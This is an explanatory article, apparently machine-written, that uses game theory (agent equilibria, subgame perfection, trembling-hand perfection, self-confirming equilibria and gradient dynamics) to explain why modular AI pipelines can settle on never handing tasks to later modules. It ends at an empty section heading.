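# When modular AI systems fail to hand off control to later components

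## A pipeline of AI modules as one player split into several

A modular AI system consists of components, or modules, that each make their own decision at their own point in the process. Modules form a pipeline when they are arranged in a chain and each can either finish the task or pass control of it to a later module, which is called a handoff. For example, a small language model that answers easy questions and sends hard ones to a larger model forms a two-module pipeline with that model. An orchestrator, which decides whether to do a task itself or give parts of it to sub-agents, is also the first module in a pipeline.

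A pipeline can fail even when every module is capable of doing its job. An early module keeps every task because the later ones would probably spoil it. They would, because they never run and so have never been corrected. The system does worse than it could, and no module can improve the result by changing only its own behaviour. Economists and game theorists worked out the structure of this failure between the 1950s and the 1970s, while studying how one person's decisions at different moments fit together. Little of that literature mentions AI pipelines, so anyone applying it to them has to work out the connection themselves.

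### The two-module example

The smallest pipeline that can fail this way has two modules. Module A acts first. It can finish the task itself, for a payoff of 1, or hand off to module B, which can act well, for a payoff of 3, or badly, for a payoff of 0. Both modules receive the same payoff, so they have no conflict of interest. This example is invented, and the calculations on it apply textbook definitions and are not published findings.

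The game tree starts at A's decision point, which has two branches. The "finish" branch leads to an end point marked 1. The "hand off" branch goes to B's decision point, where two more branches lead to end points marked 3 and 0.

An information set is a group of decision points that the module acting there cannot tell apart. Both information sets in this tree contain a single point, since B knows, when it acts, that A has handed off. A strategy assigns an action to every information set a player has, including those the strategy itself keeps the player from reaching, as Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) note in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. A plan for the whole pipeline therefore always assigns an action to both A and B, even when A's action is "finish" and B never runs. The problem comes from the action assigned to B in that case.

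| | B acts well | B acts badly |
|---|---|---|
| **A finishes** | 1 | 1 |
| **A hands off** | 3 | 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. If A and B count as two players, the table has two equilibria. One is "hand off, act well", which yields 3, the most the pipeline can produce. The other is "finish, act badly", which yields 1. There, A can't gain by handing off, because that would lower the payoff to 0. B can't gain either, because it never gets the task and its strategy doesn't affect the payoff. The pair "finish, act well" is not an equilibrium because A would gain by handing off, and "hand off, act badly" is not one because either module could gain by changing its strategy alone.

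B does not have to be hopeless for this to happen. Suppose B would act well with probability *q*. Handing off is then worth 3*q* to A, and finishing is worth 1, so A finishes whenever *q* is at most one third. A module B that gets it right three times in ten is bad enough. (To say that A "expects" B to act badly is shorthand for whatever estimate A's choice depends on, be it an explicit number or a tendency left over from training.)

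A subgame is a part of the tree that can stand as a game of its own. It starts at one decision point, contains everything that follows, and does not split any information set. B's decision point and its two branches form a subgame. Backward induction solves a tree by starting with the last subgames and working towards the root. Once B has the task, it compares 3 with 0 and acts well. B's decision point is then replaced with a 3, so A compares 1 with 3 and hands off. This procedure selects the good equilibrium over the bad one. *Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002), a survey of equilibrium concepts, traces it back at least to Zermelo in 1912.

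To show why such a step is needed, van Damme uses a game in which the first mover has the same payoffs as A: 1 for staying out, and 3 or 0 for going in, depending on the reply. The second mover gets 3 if the first mover stays out, but only 1 if the first mover goes in and meets the friendly reply. The second mover therefore benefits from the bad equilibrium, which rests on a threat to do something that would hurt both players. In the pipeline, A also stays out because 1 is more than 0, but there is no threat, and B loses exactly as much as A does.

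### One player for each decision

So far A and B have been two players, but they could just as well be one player deciding at two different times. The agent form of a game splits such a player into several by assigning each of the player's information sets to a separate player, called an agent. Each agent chooses among the actions available at its information set and receives the original player's payoff.

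*On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) attributes this idea to Harold Kuhn's 1953 paper on extensive games, which are games drawn as trees, while Van Damme attributes it to Reinhard Selten. Both attributions are defensible. Kuhn did speak of one agent per information set, but only to "personalize the interpretation", as Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2021) put it in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form*. His theory did not need these agents. He was interested in how to represent information on a tree.

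In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, Selten (1975) wanted to rule out equilibria that prescribe senseless behaviour in parts of the game that play never reaches. The normal form, the usual table of whole strategies, does not show whether an equilibrium prescribes sensible behaviour in every subgame, so he proposed the agent normal form as a better representation. As van Damme explains, a player planning one decision no longer assumes full control over the player's later decisions and is sure only that whoever makes them has the same objective, so the player becomes a "team of identically motivated agents".

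An agent equilibrium is a set of choices in which no single agent can gain by changing its own choice alone. Write *u*(*a*, *b*) for the payoff when A chooses *a* and B's strategy is *b*. The pair is an agent equilibrium if

*u*(*a*, *b*) ≥ *u*(*a′*, *b*) for every alternative *a′*, and *u*(*a*, *b*) ≥ *u*(*a*, *b′*) for every alternative *b′*.

One player who controls both moves faces a stricter test:

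*u*(*a*, *b*) ≥ *u*(*a′*, *b′*) for every pair of alternatives.

"Finish, act badly" passes the first test, by the calculation above. It fails the second because a single player can compare all four cells and choose the payoff of 3 over 1. Moving from the bad cell to the good one requires changing two entries of the plan, and each agent can change only one. If A changes first, the payoff drops to 0. If B changes first, the payoff stays the same, and a module that never runs gets no signal that would make it change. Control theorists call the first test person-by-person optimality and the second, stronger test team optimality. Any plan that passes the stronger test also passes the weaker one, so splitting a player never rules out a good plan, but it can let bad ones pass.

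*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) gives a one-player game with two information sets in which going right at both is best, but going left at both is also an equilibrium, because a player who assumes she will go left later does best to go left now. The gap between the two payoffs can be arbitrarily large. The same holds for the pipeline. If the prize for acting well rises from 3 to 300, "finish, act badly" is still an agent equilibrium, because A expects B to act badly and so compares 1 for finishing with 0 for handing off. The larger prize does make the equilibrium more fragile, since A now refuses to hand off only if B's chance of acting well is 1 in 300 or less.

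### Selves that follow one another in time

Economists reached the same construction while studying a different problem. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a consumer who plans how best to use up a fixed stock over some period, and asked whether he would still follow that plan later if everything turned out as foreseen. In general he would not, because the weight he gives to a future pleasure may depend on how far away it is. As the date approaches, the weight changes and the old plan no longer looks best. Only a consumer who discounts the future at a constant rate will still prefer his original plan at each later date.

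Strotz wrote that the consumer can bind his later self in advance, as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast, or choose the best plan among those he will actually carry out. Either way, he treats his future self as another person. "The individual over time is an infinity of individuals," Strotz writes. He compares the situation to a family of brothers in which the eldest controls the estate each year and then dies, leaving control to the next brother, who has his own favourites.

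Strotz's scheme also applies to A and B, even though they share a goal and his selves have conflicting preferences. In the scheme, every information set is a point of decision, and the decision maker cannot control what happens at later ones. Piccione and Rubinstein apply it to a person whose preferences never change. Each information set then becomes a distinct player, and all the players have the same payoff, as in the agent form. Lambert and colleagues accordingly trace the agent equilibrium to Strotz, although they trace the agent form to Kuhn.

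Both traditions assume that whoever acts now controls only the present action and must take the others as given. In Strotz's problem preferences also conflict, so it is easy to overlook what the assumption causes by itself. The two-module example keeps the assumption without the conflict, and the pipeline still gets stuck at 1.

Piccione and Rubinstein recall that when every decision maker can see everything that has happened, splitting one player into several does not change the solutions, provided the agents choose correctly in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. Economists who split a person into selves can usually rely on this condition because they assume every self is rational. A module that has never run is not guaranteed to meet it, and the equilibrium refinements that discard "finish, act badly" all enforce it in some way.

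### Isbell's organisation

Treating one decision maker as several players is sometimes a literal description. In 1957 John Isbell proposed interpreting the single player in certain games as an organisation of many agents who share the same interests and act on different occasions. Piccione and Rubinstein report this as an alternative to the usual interpretation, in which an individual forgets things. An organisation can "forget" without any lapse of memory, because its members may be unable to pass on what they know or its instructions may have to be simple enough to cover several situations at once.

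The two accounts of Isbell's idea differ on whether the agents' actions can be chosen together, which matters for pipelines. In Piccione and Rubinstein's version, the agents receive instructions, and the whole set of instructions is the organisation's strategy. Someone at headquarters could therefore set "hand off" for A and "act well" for B together, and the problem would never arise. Lambert and colleagues instead stress that the members have different roles and cannot coordinate or communicate their actions, and they judge each action on its own. Such an organisation can stay at "finish, act badly" indefinitely, even if every member is loyal, because no member can improve the outcome by changing only his own action.

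Later work on computing equilibria still uses the organisational reading. Players on a team who cannot share what they know are formally equivalent to one player who forgets, and *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) describes how researchers have used this equivalence to analyse the bidding in bridge, where two partners share a score but cannot see each other's cards. A single player who forgets can likewise be treated as a team. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) explains that analysing even a solitary agent requires notions of equilibrium because, without full memory, the agent has trouble coordinating its actions with those it takes at other times.

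### Where one agent ends and another begins

Unlike a person, an AI system does not come as a single unit, and its memory can be rearranged. In *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer (2019) argues that designers of AI systems have to settle questions that economists normally treat as already answered: where one agent ends and the next begins, what each agent aims at, and to some extent how it forms its beliefs.

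Conitzer's main example is the self-driving car. If all cars of one make have their software updated together, using data from all of them, a single car is hardly a separate agent. Yet its owner may expect it to put her safety first and keep her location private. The boundary between agents can also differ by purpose. Conitzer points out that cars could make selfish decisions while sharing all their data, or altruistic decisions while sharing little.

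Conitzer pays particular attention to memory. Economists have neglected games with forgetting, partly because experimenters cannot, or should not, make human players forget chosen facts. The designer of an AI system can choose anything from a component that immediately forgets everything to a network that instantly shares all its information about every user. Conitzer suggests that we may think of a system as several agents if two of its parts share no information, or if one part's memory is wiped before it serves a new user.

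His paper is a research agenda with no theorem or experiment about handoffs, so applying it to a pipeline is an extension, though a small one. Whether A and B are one player or two depends on which changes the procedure that sets their behaviour can compare, not on the number of programs or servers. A designer who writes both modules' rules together, or a training run that scores complete plans, can compare all four cells of the table and will pick 3. If one team tunes A against the current B while another tunes B on whatever tasks A passes along, the two teams have built the agent form, probably without meaning to, and "finish, act badly" is one of the outcomes their tuning can settle on.

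The other design choices change the example itself. If the designers reward B for speed instead of the quality of the result, A's low estimate of B may be accurate. If A has information about the task that B lacks, B may pick the wrong action even though its goal is right. In both cases A still does not hand off control, but training B to act well on the original payoffs would no longer fix the problem.

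The agent form treats the agents' choices as independent, but in current practice A and B may be two calls to the same underlying model. Conitzer discusses a related case in which two cars of the same make meet on the road, and each can drive aggressively or defensively. Under standard reasoning, each car takes the other's choice as fixed. But both run the same algorithm, so they are sure to make the same choice, and he grants that there seems to be something right in letting each car reason accordingly. This helps a pipeline only to a limited extent, because A and B face different decisions, and A's handing off is no evidence that B will act well. Shared weights matter more during training. An update that makes A hand off more often also alters B, so both entries of the plan can change together, which separate agents could not arrange. However, nothing ensures that B's entry changes for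 the better.

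## How modules with the same goal can settle on never handing off

When training changes both modules a little at a time, the behavior they settle on depends on how they behave at the start. The two-module example is small enough to work this out exactly. Let *p* be the probability that A hands off and *q* the probability that B acts well once it has the task. As before, the general theorems are published, but the calculations for this example are not.

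### The payoff and its slopes

A finishes with probability 1 − *p*, for a payoff of 1, and hands off with probability *p*, for an average payoff of 3*q*. The expected payoff of the pipeline is therefore

*U*(*p*, *q*) = (1 − *p*) + 3*pq*.

The payoff's slope in *p* (how fast it changes as *p* rises with *q* fixed) is 3*q* − 1, and its slope in *q* is 3*p*.

A's slope is negative whenever *q* is below one third, so a training method that follows the slope makes A hand off less. B's slope is never negative, so B does not learn to act badly. Whenever B gets a task, training pushes it towards acting well, but the push is proportional to *p*, so B stops learning once A stops handing off.

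At *p* = 0, B's slope is zero for every *q*, and A cannot gain by handing off if 3*q* − 1 is zero or less. Every point with *p* = 0 and *q* of one third or less is therefore an agent equilibrium, with a payoff of 1. The only other agent equilibrium is *p* = *q* = 1, with a payoff of 3, because whenever *p* is above zero, B gains by raising *q* to 1, and A then gains by raising *p* to 1.

A larger penalty for failure widens the range of bad equilibria. If a spoiled task scores −3 instead of 0, then *U* = 1 − 4*p* + 6*pq*, and A does better not handing off to any B that acts well less than two thirds of the time. Longer chains also widen the range. If failure scores 0 but two later modules must both act well, with probabilities *q* and *r*, the expected score from handing off is 3*qr*, so two equally good modules must each succeed about 58% of the time for handing off to be worthwhile. The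 slope for the middle module becomes 3*pr*, so a weak last module also weakens the training signal of the one before it.

*Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) contains a very similar formula in its study of cooperating agents that each learn from local information. Two agents choose *a* or *b* at the same moment and share a reward of 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and 0 otherwise. With *p* and *q* as their probabilities of choosing *a*, the payoff is 1 − *p* − *q* + 3*pq*. The threshold is again one third, and below it gradient ascent pushes both agents to the inferior *b*. A single learner that picks both actions together does not get stuck in this way. The second slope is 3*p* − 1 in this game and 3*p* in the pipeline. The game's second agent acts every time and gets trained towards the wrong choice, whereas B only goes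 untrained. This difference makes the pipeline's trap milder and affects how softmax policies behave.

### Where training ends up

Under continuous gradient ascent each probability changes at a rate equal to its slope, and training keeps both between 0 and 1:

d*p*/d*t* = 3*q* − 1 and d*q*/d*t* = 3*p*.

If *q* starts below one third, A hands off less and less often while B improves. The outcome depends on whether *q* reaches one third before *p* reaches zero.

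To see which happens first, let *s* = *p* + *q* − 1/3. Adding the two rates gives d*s*/d*t* = 3*s*, so *s* moves away from zero exponentially and never changes sign. If *s* starts out positive, *p* cannot hit zero while *q* is still below one third, because *s* would then be negative. The pair escapes and ends at *p* = *q* = 1. If *s* starts out negative, *q* can never reach one third, and *p* falls until it hits zero. The pair therefore escapes only if *p* + *q* starts above one third. (From exactly one third, it creeps towards *p* = 0, *q* = 1/3 and never arrives.)

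The two rates also determine where the path stops, because *p*² − (1/3 − *q*)² stays constant along it. If the path starts at *p* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.1, this quantity is about −0.0144. When *p* reaches zero, *q* is therefore about 0.12 below one third, or about 0.21.

| Start | *p* + *q* | Lowest *p* on the way | End point | Payoff, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.2, *q* = 0.1 | 0.30 | 0 | *p* = 0, *q* ≈ 0.21 | 0.86 to 1 |
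| *p* = 0.3, *q* = 0 | 0.30 | 0 | *p* = 0, *q* ≈ 0.19 | 0.70 to 1 |
| *p* = 0.2, *q* = 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.15 | *p* = 1, *q* = 1 | 0.92 to 3 |
| *p* = 0.05, *q* = 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.04 | *p* = 1, *q* = 1 | 0.995 to 3 |

In the first row, B has doubled its success rate by the time it stops receiving tasks. In all four rows, A begins by handing off less, and the payoff rises throughout, whether the run fails or succeeds. Someone watching only the payoff could not tell failed runs from successful ones until the payoff in the successful runs passed 1, which happens just as *q* crosses one third.

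If every starting point were equally likely, only one in eighteen would get stuck. That share is probably too low for real pipelines, where a new B often starts out weak and a cautious A rarely hands off at first. Even with equally likely starting points, the share rises to two in nine with the penalty of 3 for a spoiled task.

Relative learning speed also matters. If B learns about 1.4 times as fast as A, the pair that starts at *p* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.1 no longer settles on never handing off. The extreme case is training B completely before A starts to adapt.

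*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (2026) discusses similar remedies for a game in which two players share a large payoff if both move but lose if only one does, so staying put is an equilibrium. Researchers have tried giving learners optimistic initial estimates or making them lenient about bad early results. The paper classes these methods as ways of selecting an equilibrium, not as better learning. This description also fits the pipeline, where an optimistic start puts the pair on the right side of the line *p* + *q* = 1/3 without changing the slopes.

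### Softmax policies stall instead of stopping

A neural network usually computes a score for each option, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities such as *p*, which can never be exactly 0 or 1. Training then follows the slope with respect to the scores. The slope is *p*(1 − *p*)(3*q* − 1) for A's handoff score and 3*pq*(1 − *q*) for B's score for acting well.

Zhang and colleagues give the general formula behind these expressions. The slope for an action is its advantage over the current policy, multiplied by how often the situation arises and by how often the policy already takes that action. An untrained B is at a disadvantage because both frequencies are low. It seldom receives tasks and seldom handles them well.

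Since *p* never reaches zero, B never stops learning entirely, and with exact gradients the two-module pipeline always escapes. When *p* is small, it shrinks at a rate proportional to *p*², while *q* grows at a rate proportional to *p*, so the fall in *p* slows more than the rise in *q*. Starting from *p* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.1, *p* falls to about 0.06, *q* passes one third, and A starts handing off more again.

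This escape can be slow. If *q* starts at 0.1, it takes about 40 units of training time to reach one third when *p* starts at 0.2, roughly 1,000 when *p* starts at 0.01, and roughly 10,000 when *p* starts at 0.001. At that last value, B receives at most one task in a thousand, and a training run with a fixed budget will probably end before *q* reaches one third. The escape also depends on A drawing its action at random. If A always takes the option with the higher score, *p* is zero in practice and B gets no tasks. Softmax does not help in the simultaneous game of Zhang and colleagues, because both slopes there still point in the wrong direction.

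Their remedy is to add a bonus for entropy, or randomness, to each agent's objective. The bonus's weight at each state is fixed in advance, however often the agent visits that state. In the pipeline, the bonus would pull *q* towards one half even if B almost never ran, and a *q* of one half is enough to make A's slope positive. This works partly because B has only two options. With ten options and one good one, the bonus would pull *q* towards 0.1, and any escape from never handing off would have to come from the bonus on A's choice, which keeps A handing off some of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove that a strong enough bonus leads to the global optimum of the payoff plus the bonus, not of the payoff alone, so the agents always remain somewhat random.

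### Bad equilibria are places where gradients stop

*U* is a polynomial in the modules' probabilities, as it is for any finite pipeline. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* uses this fact to connect equilibria with the stopping points of gradient ascent.

The stopping points are called Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) points. At a KKT point of the two-module pipeline, the slope for *p* is zero if *p* lies strictly between 0 and 1, zero or negative if *p* = 0, and zero or positive if *p* = 1. The same conditions apply to *q*. Each slope is therefore either zero or points out of the allowed range, where training cannot go. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) equivalently describes KKT points as those where taking a small gradient step and then moving back to the nearest allowed point changes nothing. The pipeline's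 KKT points are *p* = *q* = 1 and every point with *p* = 0 and *q* of one third or less, which are exactly the equilibria found above.

The paper proves that the two sets always coincide if "equilibrium" means an equilibrium under causal decision theory and "generalized thirding". These two ideas matter only when the same information set can come up more than once in a run, as when an orchestrator with no memory is called at several stages and cannot tell which stage it is at. Under causal decision theory, the orchestrator treats its choice as affecting only the present call and takes its behaviour at the other calls as given. To estimate which call this is, it uses generalized thirding, which gives each possible call a probability in proportion to how often the current strategy leads to it. The name comes from the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which "thirders" answer one third. A and B each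 act at most once per run, so for them these equilibria are the same as agent equilibria.

The definition requires good choices only at information sets that the strategy reaches with positive probability. The paper shows that the slopes also depend on whether play reaches an information set. The slope for an action equals the expected payoff from taking it multiplied by how often play visits the information set, so it is zero if play never goes there. For example, B's slope of 3*p* is a payoff of 3 multiplied by a visit frequency of *p*. In a pipeline of any size, the gradient of the overall payoff therefore contains no information about how to improve a module that never runs.

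Some KKT points are not even local maxima. In the paper's example, a player makes the same three-way choice twice without being able to tell the two occasions apart, and earns 5 only by choosing L and then R. Always choosing the middle option earns nothing, but it is still an equilibrium because a single deviation cannot produce both L and R. Shifting a small probability ε evenly to L and R would earn 5(ε/2)², but this gain is second-order, so the slope there is zero. The pipeline has one such point, at *p* = 0 and *q* = 1/3, where raising both probabilities by ε adds 3ε². Small random disturbances would move the pipeline away from that point. At lower values of *q*, the slope pulls *p* back to zero after a small disturbance, but B learns a little from each accidental handoff, which is why trembles can help.

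The paper also shows that computing such an equilibrium is CLS-complete, meaning that the problem belongs to the class CLS and is as hard as any problem in it. CLS, for "continuous local search", contains problems that always have a solution, which amounts to a point that no small step would noticeably improve. No one knows a fast general method for solving them when the answer has to be very precise. Computing the equilibrium is CLS-hard even for trees six levels deep with two actions at each information set. The proof that the problem belongs to CLS also requires an easily computed lower bound on how often play visits any information set that it visits at all.

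*Imperfect-Recall Games* removes the condition by measuring each possible gain from before the start of play, and adds that reaching moderate precision takes only polynomial time. The choice of measure matters a lot for a neglected module. At *p* = 0.001 and *q* = 0.1, B could gain 2.7 by acting well once it has a task, but measured from before the start of play, that gain is only 0.0027. A training run that stops when no module can add more than 0.003 would stop here.

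Gradient training therefore has more difficulty reaching a good equilibrium than reaching some equilibrium to ordinary precision. Finding the best plan is NP-hard, and so is deciding whether any equilibrium reaches a given payoff, so there is no efficient general test for whether a pipeline that has stopped improving could do much better. These are worst-case results about large trees, and anyone can find the best plan for A and B by inspection. For a larger pipeline, though, they mean that a flat training curve is weak evidence of good tuning.

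The choice of algorithm still matters. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, compared several algorithms on 61 generated problems. A commercial solver that guarantees the global optimum converged only on tiny instances. Projected gradient methods scaled better, but a family of algorithms called regret matching converged faster, often by orders of magnitude, and consistently reached payoffs at least as high. For each option, regret matching keeps a running total of how much better that option would have done than the current mix. It then chooses among options in proportion to their positive totals.

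The pipeline shows how this could help. The version that resets negative totals to zero succeeds from *p* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.1, where gradient ascent fails. After one update, *p* drops to 0 but *q* rises to 1, because the probabilities depend only on the proportions between the totals, and B's signal, though tiny, favors only one option. Handing off is then worth 3 to A, and after two more updates both probabilities are 1. If *p* starts at exactly zero, though, B's totals stay at zero and neither probability changes. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* shows that regret matching converges to the same set of equilibria as gradient ascent, so it tends to do better but isn't guaranteed to. It also needs a separate total for every option at every decision point, which a large neural network does not keep.

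### When every part is right about the next

At a bad equilibrium, A judges B correctly, because with *q* at 0.21, B would spoil most tasks. The LessWrong post *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria*, written in the MATS research programme under Richard Ngo's mentorship, gives a formal example of the same point for a single agent acting at different times.

The agent in the post faces the same choice at every step, forever. Its reward is the discounted sum of the choices' values, so later choices count for less. Each step has its own "temporal instance", a function from the history so far to a choice. Each instance has beliefs about how its successors will respond to any history. The agent is "locally rational" if no instance, given its beliefs, could raise the expected reward by changing only its own choice. This is the agent equilibrium with the beliefs made explicit.

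The post's agent does badly even though it is locally rational and every instance is confidently correct about its successors. Each instance sticks to a poor choice because later instances would permanently punish any departure. In an example with numbers that are not from the post, the choices are worth 0, 1 and 2. Every instance chooses 1 as long as all earlier ones did, and after any departure every instance chooses 0 forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, conforming is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10, while choosing 2 earns 2 once and nothing afterwards. Each instance therefore conforms, although if every instance chose 2, the total would be worth 20.

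The author doubts that later instances would carry out the threat if one instance called the bluff by choosing 2. In the numerical version, an instance in the punishment phase could gain by choosing 2, even if all its successors went on punishing. Local rationality still allows such a threat, because it tests each instance only on the history that actually occurs. The standard fix is to require sensible choices after every history, but the author is not satisfied with that either, since people and institutions do sometimes punish at their own expense. The author suggests that the threat would be credible only if extreme distrust of its future selves were part of the agent's identity, and describes the example agent as "obtusely dumb".

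This doubt is much weaker for the pipeline, which involves no threat. If A handed off tomorrow, an untrained B would most likely fail. An informal example from the post is closer to the pipeline. A man called Dean works late every night because he does not believe he would work hard tomorrow if he went to bed early. Nobody is threatening him, and if he is right about himself, he is in A's position.

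### When the first module is wrong

Dean may also be wrong, and he will not find out if he never goes to bed early. In the same way, A can underestimate B and never find out because it never hands off. Suppose B acts well nine times in ten but A's estimate is two in ten, perhaps because the developers replaced B with a better model and left A as it was. A expects to earn 0.6 by handing off, so it finishes every task itself and earns 1, even though handing off would earn 2.7 on average.

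This is what *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) calls a self-confirming equilibrium. Each player does the best it can given its beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play but may be wrong about what players would do in situations that play never reaches. The players can repeat the equilibrium indefinitely without seeing evidence against their beliefs. It is not an agent equilibrium, since A could gain by changing only its own choice.

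A better model of the situation does not fix the error by itself. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, point out that a player with a correct model of the game can still hold false beliefs about off-path situations, because those situations never produce data. They contrast this with misspecification, in which the player's model rules out the truth and even plentiful data can mislead the player. If A merely lacked data, it would soon correct itself once it began handing off, but if it could not represent the possibility of a reliable B, it would stay wrong even after thousands of handoffs.

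Fudenberg and Levine's 2009 review *Learning and Equilibrium* notes that with two players, the two kinds of equilibrium lead to the same visible outcomes. Records of a two-module pipeline that never hands off therefore cannot show whether B is bad at the tasks or A is mistaken about B. Finding out requires giving B some tasks. If A is mistaken, it needs only a new estimate, but if B is bad, it needs training before any handoff helps.

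With three players, false beliefs can produce outcomes that no ordinary equilibrium allows. Fudenberg and Levine describe a game in which two players avoid a third because they hold opposite beliefs about it. Their players have different payoffs, but the same thing can happen when the payoff is shared. Suppose A sends each task either to B or straight to C, and B either finishes it for a payoff of 1 or sends it to C. C chooses left or right without knowing who sent the task. Left yields 3 if A sent it and 0 if B did, while right yields 0 if A sent it and 3 if B did. If A expects C to go right and B expects C to go left, both avoid C and the shared payoff is 1. Yet whatever C would actually do, at least one of them would average 1.5 or more by sending C the task.

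Occasional experiments would expose such errors, but they have to continue. Fudenberg and Levine consider players who experiment less as they learn, with probability 1/*t* in round *t*. A player that acts in every round still experiments infinitely often, because the sum of 1/*t* grows without limit. In a pipeline where A hands off only as an experiment, B tries something new only when its own experiment coincides with one of A's, which has probability 1/*t*². Those probabilities add up to about 1.6, so B can expect fewer than two such trials however long training lasts. Fudenberg and Levine report that if players keep experimenting at a fixed rate, many reasonable learning rules lead to the backward-induction solution, in which A hands off and B acts well.

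## Subgame perfection, trembles and training the last module first

"Finish, act badly" counts as an agent equilibrium only because B's bad plan doesn't affect the payoff while B never runs. Game theorists therefore check each decision as though play had reached it. A set of strategies is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if it is an equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches.

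When the modules share a payoff and each can see everything that has happened, subgame perfection rules out the trap. As Piccione and Rubinstein state the theorem, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the agent form is an optimal strategy for the undivided player, and every optimal course of play results from some subgame-perfect equilibrium.

The converse holds for optimal play but not for every optimal strategy, because an optimal strategy can include a bad action at a point that play never reaches. Suppose B's best result were worth 0.5 instead of 3. A should then finish, for a payoff of 1, whatever B would do. "Finish, act badly" and "finish, act well" would both be optimal and look the same from outside, but only the second would be subgame-perfect.

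### Why one change at a time is enough

The theorem depends on the one-deviation property. If changing a plan's action at a single decision point, while keeping the rest of the plan, never improves the payoff from that point on, then no larger revision does either. This must hold at every decision point, including those the plan never reaches. Ray's *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle* traces the idea to David Blackwell's 1965 work on dynamic programming, which solves a long decision problem by working backwards from its end.

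The proof for a finite tree also works backwards. It assumes that a plan passes the test but a rival plan does better, and it starts at the last decision point where the two differ. The plans agree after that point, so the difference there is a single change to the original, which gains nothing because the original passed the test. Changing the rival to match the original at that point therefore loses nothing and leaves one fewer difference. Repeating this step turns the rival into the original without any loss, so the rival could not have been better.

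In the agent form, each agent controls one decision, so a plan is an equilibrium in every subgame exactly when it passes this test. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger (2015) make the same link for games with several players. They note that backward induction finds exactly the subgame-perfect equilibria in finite games with perfect information, and they call this equivalence essentially a one-shot deviation principle.

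The proof fails for agent equilibria because they measure every gain from the start of play. The last point where the better plan, "hand off, act well", differs from "finish, act badly" is B's action. If A hands off, switching B from acting well to acting badly lowers the payoff by 3. The agent equilibrium test misses this loss because it evaluates a change in B only while A finishes every task.

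Trained modules are never exactly optimal, so an approximate version of the result is more useful to a designer. Lambert and colleagues prove one for players who forget nothing. If no single change gains more than ε at any decision point, no revision of the plan gains more than ε times the number of decisions still to come. Shortfalls therefore add rather than multiply, and a pipeline of five modules, each within 0.1 of its best choice, is within 0.5 of the optimum. But each module must be within 0.1 given that it has the task. A module B that acts well three times in ten falls short by 2.1 on that measure, and the pipeline that avoids it falls short by 2.

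### When the modules cannot see everything

Hidden information weakens subgame perfection. Suppose four tasks in five are of kind X and the rest are of kind Y, and neither module can tell them apart. B can use method x or method y. The matching method earns 3 and the other earns 0. The best plan is for A to hand off and B to use x, which averages 2.4. Under the plan "finish, use y", handing off would average only 0.6 because B would use y, so A finishes the task itself and B never runs.

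If the tree starts with the random draw of the kind, B's two decision points, one per kind, are in the same information set, so no subgame can start at B. The only subgame is the whole game, so the bad plan counts as subgame-perfect.

Selten had introduced subgame perfection in 1965 under the plain name "perfect". In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* he called that name premature and kept it for a stricter concept, now usually known as trembling-hand perfection. A tremble is a small forced probability of taking each action. Selten's method is to make every player tremble, find an equilibrium of the altered game, and then let the trembles shrink to zero. The equilibria that survive as limits of this process are perfect. He proved that every perfect equilibrium is subgame-perfect, and that every finite game with perfect recall has at least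 one. (A player has perfect recall if it never forgets what it knew or did.)

In the example with two kinds of task, A must now hand off at least a fraction ε of the time. B therefore receives some tasks, four in five of them of kind X, so it uses x as often as the rules allow, and A then gains by handing off. The same happens in the original example, where B's slope is 3*p*, which is at least 3ε, so its only best reply is to act well as often as it can. The bad equilibrium disappears however small ε is, because an equilibrium depends only on the sign of the slope. Training also depends on the size of the slope, which becomes a problem in long chains.

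*Sequential Equilibria* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) instead uses beliefs to deal with unreached decisions. Each information set has a belief, which gives a probability for each decision point in it. Every decision must be part of an optimal strategy for the rest of the game, given that belief. Under this condition alone, B could still use method y if it believed that most of the tasks it would receive were of kind Y. Beliefs must therefore also be consistent, meaning that they are limits of the beliefs Bayes' rule gives when every action has positive probability. Since A cannot tell the kinds apart, even an accidental handoff leaves the odds at four to one, so B has to use x.

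With perfect recall, sequential equilibrium replaces subgame perfection in the theorem. Piccione and Rubinstein report that the sequential equilibria of the agent form produce exactly the same distributions of outcomes as the undivided player's optimal strategies. They credit this result to Hendon, Jacobsen and Sloth, whose *The One-Deviation Principle for Sequential Rationality* shows that a weak consistency condition on beliefs is enough for the one-deviation property to carry over. The equivalence fails when a later module lacks information that an earlier one had.

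Some of the difficulty comes from how one draws the tree. If the kind is drawn after A's choice instead, the tree describes the same pipeline and regains the missing subgame. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) avoids this choice by using a graph with one node per variable, which often reveals more subgames than the tree. In one example, a worker who knows her own temperament decides whether to go to university, and a firm that sees only the degree decides whether to hire her. If the firm's profit depends on the degree but not on her temperament, the tree has no smaller subgame, while the graph contains three parts that can stand alone. In a pipeline, each such part is a candidate for separate training.

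### Which concept rules out the trap

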